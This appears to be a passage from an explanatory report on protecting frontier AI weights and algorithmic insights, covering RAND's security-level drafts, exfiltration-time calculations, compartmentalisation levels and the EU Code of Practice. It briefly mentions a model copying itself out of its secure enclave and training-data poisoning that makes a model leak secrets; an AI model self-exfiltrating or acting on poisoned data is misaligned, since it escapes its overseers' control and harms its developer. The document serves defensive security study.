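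The limits on people are just as strict. The company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels and repeats background checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Operations on the weights need two approvals, at least one from someone at the highest level.

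The protected areas have no wireless devices and, except where safety codes require them, no windows. Metal enclosures around the computers in an enclave have to reduce radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The AI chips must prevent the host computer from reading their memory and reject any code without a valid signature. An attacker could still leak the weights by running harmless-looking operations from signed code in a certain order, so the developer has to prevent that too.

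#### What the draft leaves open

Some of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends partly on the main processor, and that chipmakers' security plans don't cover physical attacks. They also require developers to screen all incoming data for poisoned examples. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it because, as they concede, no known method works reliably against a skilled attacker.

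Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a foreign state's agents. Governments have records and legal powers that companies lack, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely an employer can monitor people. Their draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, which would put that person under pressure to approve an expensive building on time. They list the value of this self-certification as an open question.

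The draft gives no figure for the limit on outgoing data. It also includes no measures specifically to stop a model from copying itself out of the enclave, although many of the defences against spies would help prevent this.

### A weight file and a line of code

The time a thief needs to send a file through a limited connection is

t = 8S / r

where S is the file's size in bytes and r is the limit in bits per second. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters at two bytes each, which makes 800 GB. At 10 gigabits a second, copying it would take about 11 minutes. If the hardware allowed only 200 kilobits a second, it would take 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or just over a year. These figures are illustrative.

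A limit that low still leaves the model useful inside the company. It allows 25,000 bytes a second, or about 6,000 tokens of plain text, which is enough to give 120 researchers 50 tokens a second each but not to support a public service with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

A thief could shorten the year by compressing the weights. Storing each one in four bits instead of 16 would cut the file to 200 GB and the time to about three months, with some loss of quality. The thief would also have to use nearly all the capacity, and the researchers would notice if their answers stopped arriving. The invented firm's 16 GB model would get out in about a week, so the method protects large models best. Thiergart and colleagues also assume a large model, and call for other controls if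 the model isn't much larger than its legitimate output.

Now take the researcher's technique of beginning the training with the shortest letters. The code for this is one line:

```python
letters.sort(key=len)
```

The line has 21 characters, or 168 bits, and would pass through the same connection in less than a thousandth of a second. To delay it by a year, the firm would have to slow the connection to one bit every 52 hours, which would make the model unusable. The thief also doesn't need the connection, because a visitor could read the line on a screen, and the researcher could explain it over dinner without mentioning code.

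Unlike stolen weights, the line is useless without letters, summaries and computing power, but a thief who has those can use it in every later model.

### How RAND studied algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scheme to secrets of this second kind. It defines algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve AI systems. These include ways to design and train a model, improve it after the main training, and run it more cheaply. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and public knowledge, unless a company has built that knowledge into a private implementation. The researcher's line of code might barely qualify, because the general idea of starting with easier examples is well known.

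Insights can be very valuable. According to research cited in the study, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year's improvements reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 2¹²ᐟ⁸, or about 2.8. A rival that was a year behind and stole all of them could, in principle, train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power it would otherwise have needed.

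Twenty experts took part in the study, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. The team also held eight 45-minute interviews. The experts judged whether each class of attacker could carry out each attack and whether the defences would work. The researchers converted the answers to a five-point scale and compared the attackers' strength with the defences'. They strengthened or relaxed the security levels where the two didn't match.

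The study lists only one participant under AI research and one under AI safety. Most of the others came from security engineering, security management or similar fields, and three were experts in human intelligence, the work of getting secrets from people. The results are therefore a better guide to how someone might steal an insight than to how much the defences would slow research.

#### Forty-four ways to steal an idea

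Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors. They describe 38 as inherited from the study of weights and six as new:

- getting an employee to reveal an insight in conversation
- obtaining one from a former employee
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later gives insights away

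The two summaries overlap less than one would expect from these numbers. Eight vectors in the 2024 summary, including distillation and password guessing, are missing from the new one. Eight others, such as leaks through coding assistants, appear only in the new summary but aren't marked as new. A developer that wants to protect both its weights and its insights should therefore use both lists.

The experts thought that even an amateur could carry out several of the attacks, such as using an exposed password or exploiting a badly configured system. They worried most about people. An employee who isn't a spy can still give away a valuable technique at a conference, and encryption can't prevent that. Internal AI tools are also a risk, because a coding assistant that can read every team's code might reveal one team's methods to another.

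Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal, so a developer can't rely on complexity to protect its best secrets. The attention mechanism behind modern language models was a major advance, yet a researcher could have explained its main idea in a phone call.

### From need-to-know to separate buildings

Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but insights are in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing information, staff and systems so that few people or machines hold the whole. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. Each level includes the protection for weights at the corresponding level and adds to it, partly because weights can reveal how a developer made them.

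In an example that illustrates the levels, an invented company's training team has found a much cheaper way to train models. A researcher on the data team wants to know how well the method works with different kinds of data.

| Level | Main limits | How the researcher gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Basic security, but no compartments | She reads the whole method in the other team's files |
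| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Named compartments with their own confidentiality agreements, monitored transfers, and no personal devices | A member of the other team writes a summary that leaves out the method, and the system logs the transfer |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, screening at exits, and approval for foreign travel | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark identifying her copy |
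| ISL5 | Separate buildings and suppliers, no remote work, and staff confined to one compartment | She doesn't know who is on the other team, and two people deliver the summary on a drive |

At ISL1, an attacker who took over any employee's account could read the method. At ISL2, the attacker would need an account with access to the training team's files. At ISL4, an attacker who controlled all the data team's servers could read only the summary, because the training team's files use different keys. If the researcher wrote a document based on the summary, it would inherit the summary's restrictions, much as artefacts inherit labels in Denning's model.

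Separating an answer from a secret is often harder than it looks in the example. If the researcher at the invented firm asked why the order of the letters mattered, an honest summary would have to include the insight that short letters should come first. Leaving it out would protect the secret but make the summary useless.

ISL4 also includes canary traps, in which the developer gives different people slightly different versions of a secret. If a version turns up at a rival, the developer knows whose copy leaked. The versions of a training method, for example, could differ in a setting that hardly matters. The drawback is that staff may make decisions using a document their employer has deliberately made inaccurate.

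A developer can choose different levels for different assets. For example, it could protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought thieves were more likely to go after the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say which insights deserve protection, and they accept that publishing some may benefit society.

### Whether strict compartments are worth the cost

The experts agreed that access to insights should be compartmentalised, that insiders are a major risk, and on what the two lowest levels should contain. They disagreed about measures such as soundproofing and shielding against radio emissions. Most of those with a background in intelligence considered these essential for protection against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or worth the money. They also disagreed about restrictions on daily work. Hardly anyone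 denied that the strictest measures were costly or that strong protection required them, but the experts disputed whether a particular company's secrets justified the cost.

#### The case for strict compartments

The main argument for strict compartments is that a capable state will probably get in somewhere. RAND estimates that leading states can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year. If every researcher knows everything, a state needs to recruit only one of them.

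Suppose a developer divides its secrets among five compartments, and an attacker has a 30% chance of getting into each. If the attempts are independent, as separate keys, staff and suppliers are meant to ensure, the chance of getting into all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Without compartments, one successful attempt would be enough to get everything. The attacker still has an 83% chance of getting into at least one compartment. Compartments are therefore good at preventing the loss of everything, but dividing up the other secrets does little to protect an insight worth more than all of them together.

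#### Slower research

Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, which strict compartments make difficult. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that ISL5's ban on working in more than one compartment is particularly hard to reconcile with AI research.

The delay from compartments could set a developer back more than a theft would. Suppose a developer's insights would normally make training three times as efficient each year, or nine times over two years. If compartments slowed this work by 20%, the gain over two years would be 3¹·⁶, or about 5.8 times. The developer would certainly lose more than a third of its gain to avoid a theft that might never happen. The 20% is invented, and the study doesn't measure the real figure.

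Supporters can reply that a developer needs strict compartments for only a few insights and can leave everyone else at ISL2 or ISL3. This works well for a technique that one small team uses, but less well for one that engineers throughout the company need every day. Secrecy is also less valuable the sooner rivals are likely to discover an insight themselves. If they are likely to do so within months, the developer would do better to use the insight quickly than to build a separate facility for it.

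#### Weaker scrutiny inside the company

People who can't see each other's work can't correct it. The invented firm takes this risk by keeping its researcher away from the letters. In a company that develops dangerous models, the same separation could hide a safety problem. An employee might see a worrying test result without knowing that another team had found something similar, and confidentiality agreements could make her afraid to ask.

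Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for protected channels for whistleblowers from ISL2 upwards and independent security assessments of each compartment at ISL4. The channels help only if someone knows enough to be concerned, and the assessments test whether secrets can escape, not whether the research is sound or safe. A better remedy would be to give a few safety reviewers access to several compartments, though this would make them obvious targets for a foreign state. At ISL5 it would also conflict with the rule that staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one. The risk seems worth taking for a company whose models could endanger the public, because otherwise nobody below its top management may understand the whole system.

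#### Harder access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have the same difficulty and may have less power to insist on access. Under the SL5 draft, an evaluator without the highest internal clearance would need a constant escort in protected areas and couldn't run a new test in an enclave until the company had tested and signed the code. ISL5 goes further by limiting the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, which would normally exclude a foreign government's evaluators.

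Many tests need only the model's answers, but the company controls what the evaluator receives. If it removed the model's reasoning to save capacity, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest, the evaluator would lose some of the most useful evidence about why the model behaved as it did. The company could avoid this loss by letting evaluators read the full answers inside the enclave. It would have to clear the evaluators and prepare their tools well in advance, since background checks and code reviews take time.

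Most developers are better off with ISL2 and much of ISL3, which stop the easiest thefts without preventing researchers from working together. ISL4 and ISL5 are justified only for an insight that is extremely valuable, likely to stay secret for years, and needed by only a few people. Some secrets probably meet all three conditions, but a developer that applied the strictest rules to everything would accept all the drawbacks of those rules for many secrets that don't.

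### What developers report and what the EU asks of them

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that many developers of private models already have the measures in ISL1 and ISL2, but this is an informed guess that isn't based on an inspection. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but they don't necessarily endorse all of it, and their involvement isn't evidence that either company meets it.

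Developers' own statements are also hard to check. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time, including two-person approval for access to weights and an early version of a limit on outgoing data. It aimed these controls mainly at non-state attackers. Anthropic didn't publish the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. In the same year, Google DeepMind used RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities, but a recommendation doesn't show that the company has reached that level.

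The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security measures apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. A developer that signs this part of the code has to say which attackers it intends to keep out, and these must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. It also has to keep a register of every place where it stores unreleased weights, encrypt them, restrict the people and software that can reach them, and have outsiders review its security. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

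Every signatory must plan for attackers roughly equivalent to RAND's class 3. Signatories must also consider any other attackers they expect, which could include states, but each company decides for itself which to expect. The code's most detailed measures concern weights, so a developer could probably follow all of those measures and still let every researcher read its entire training method.
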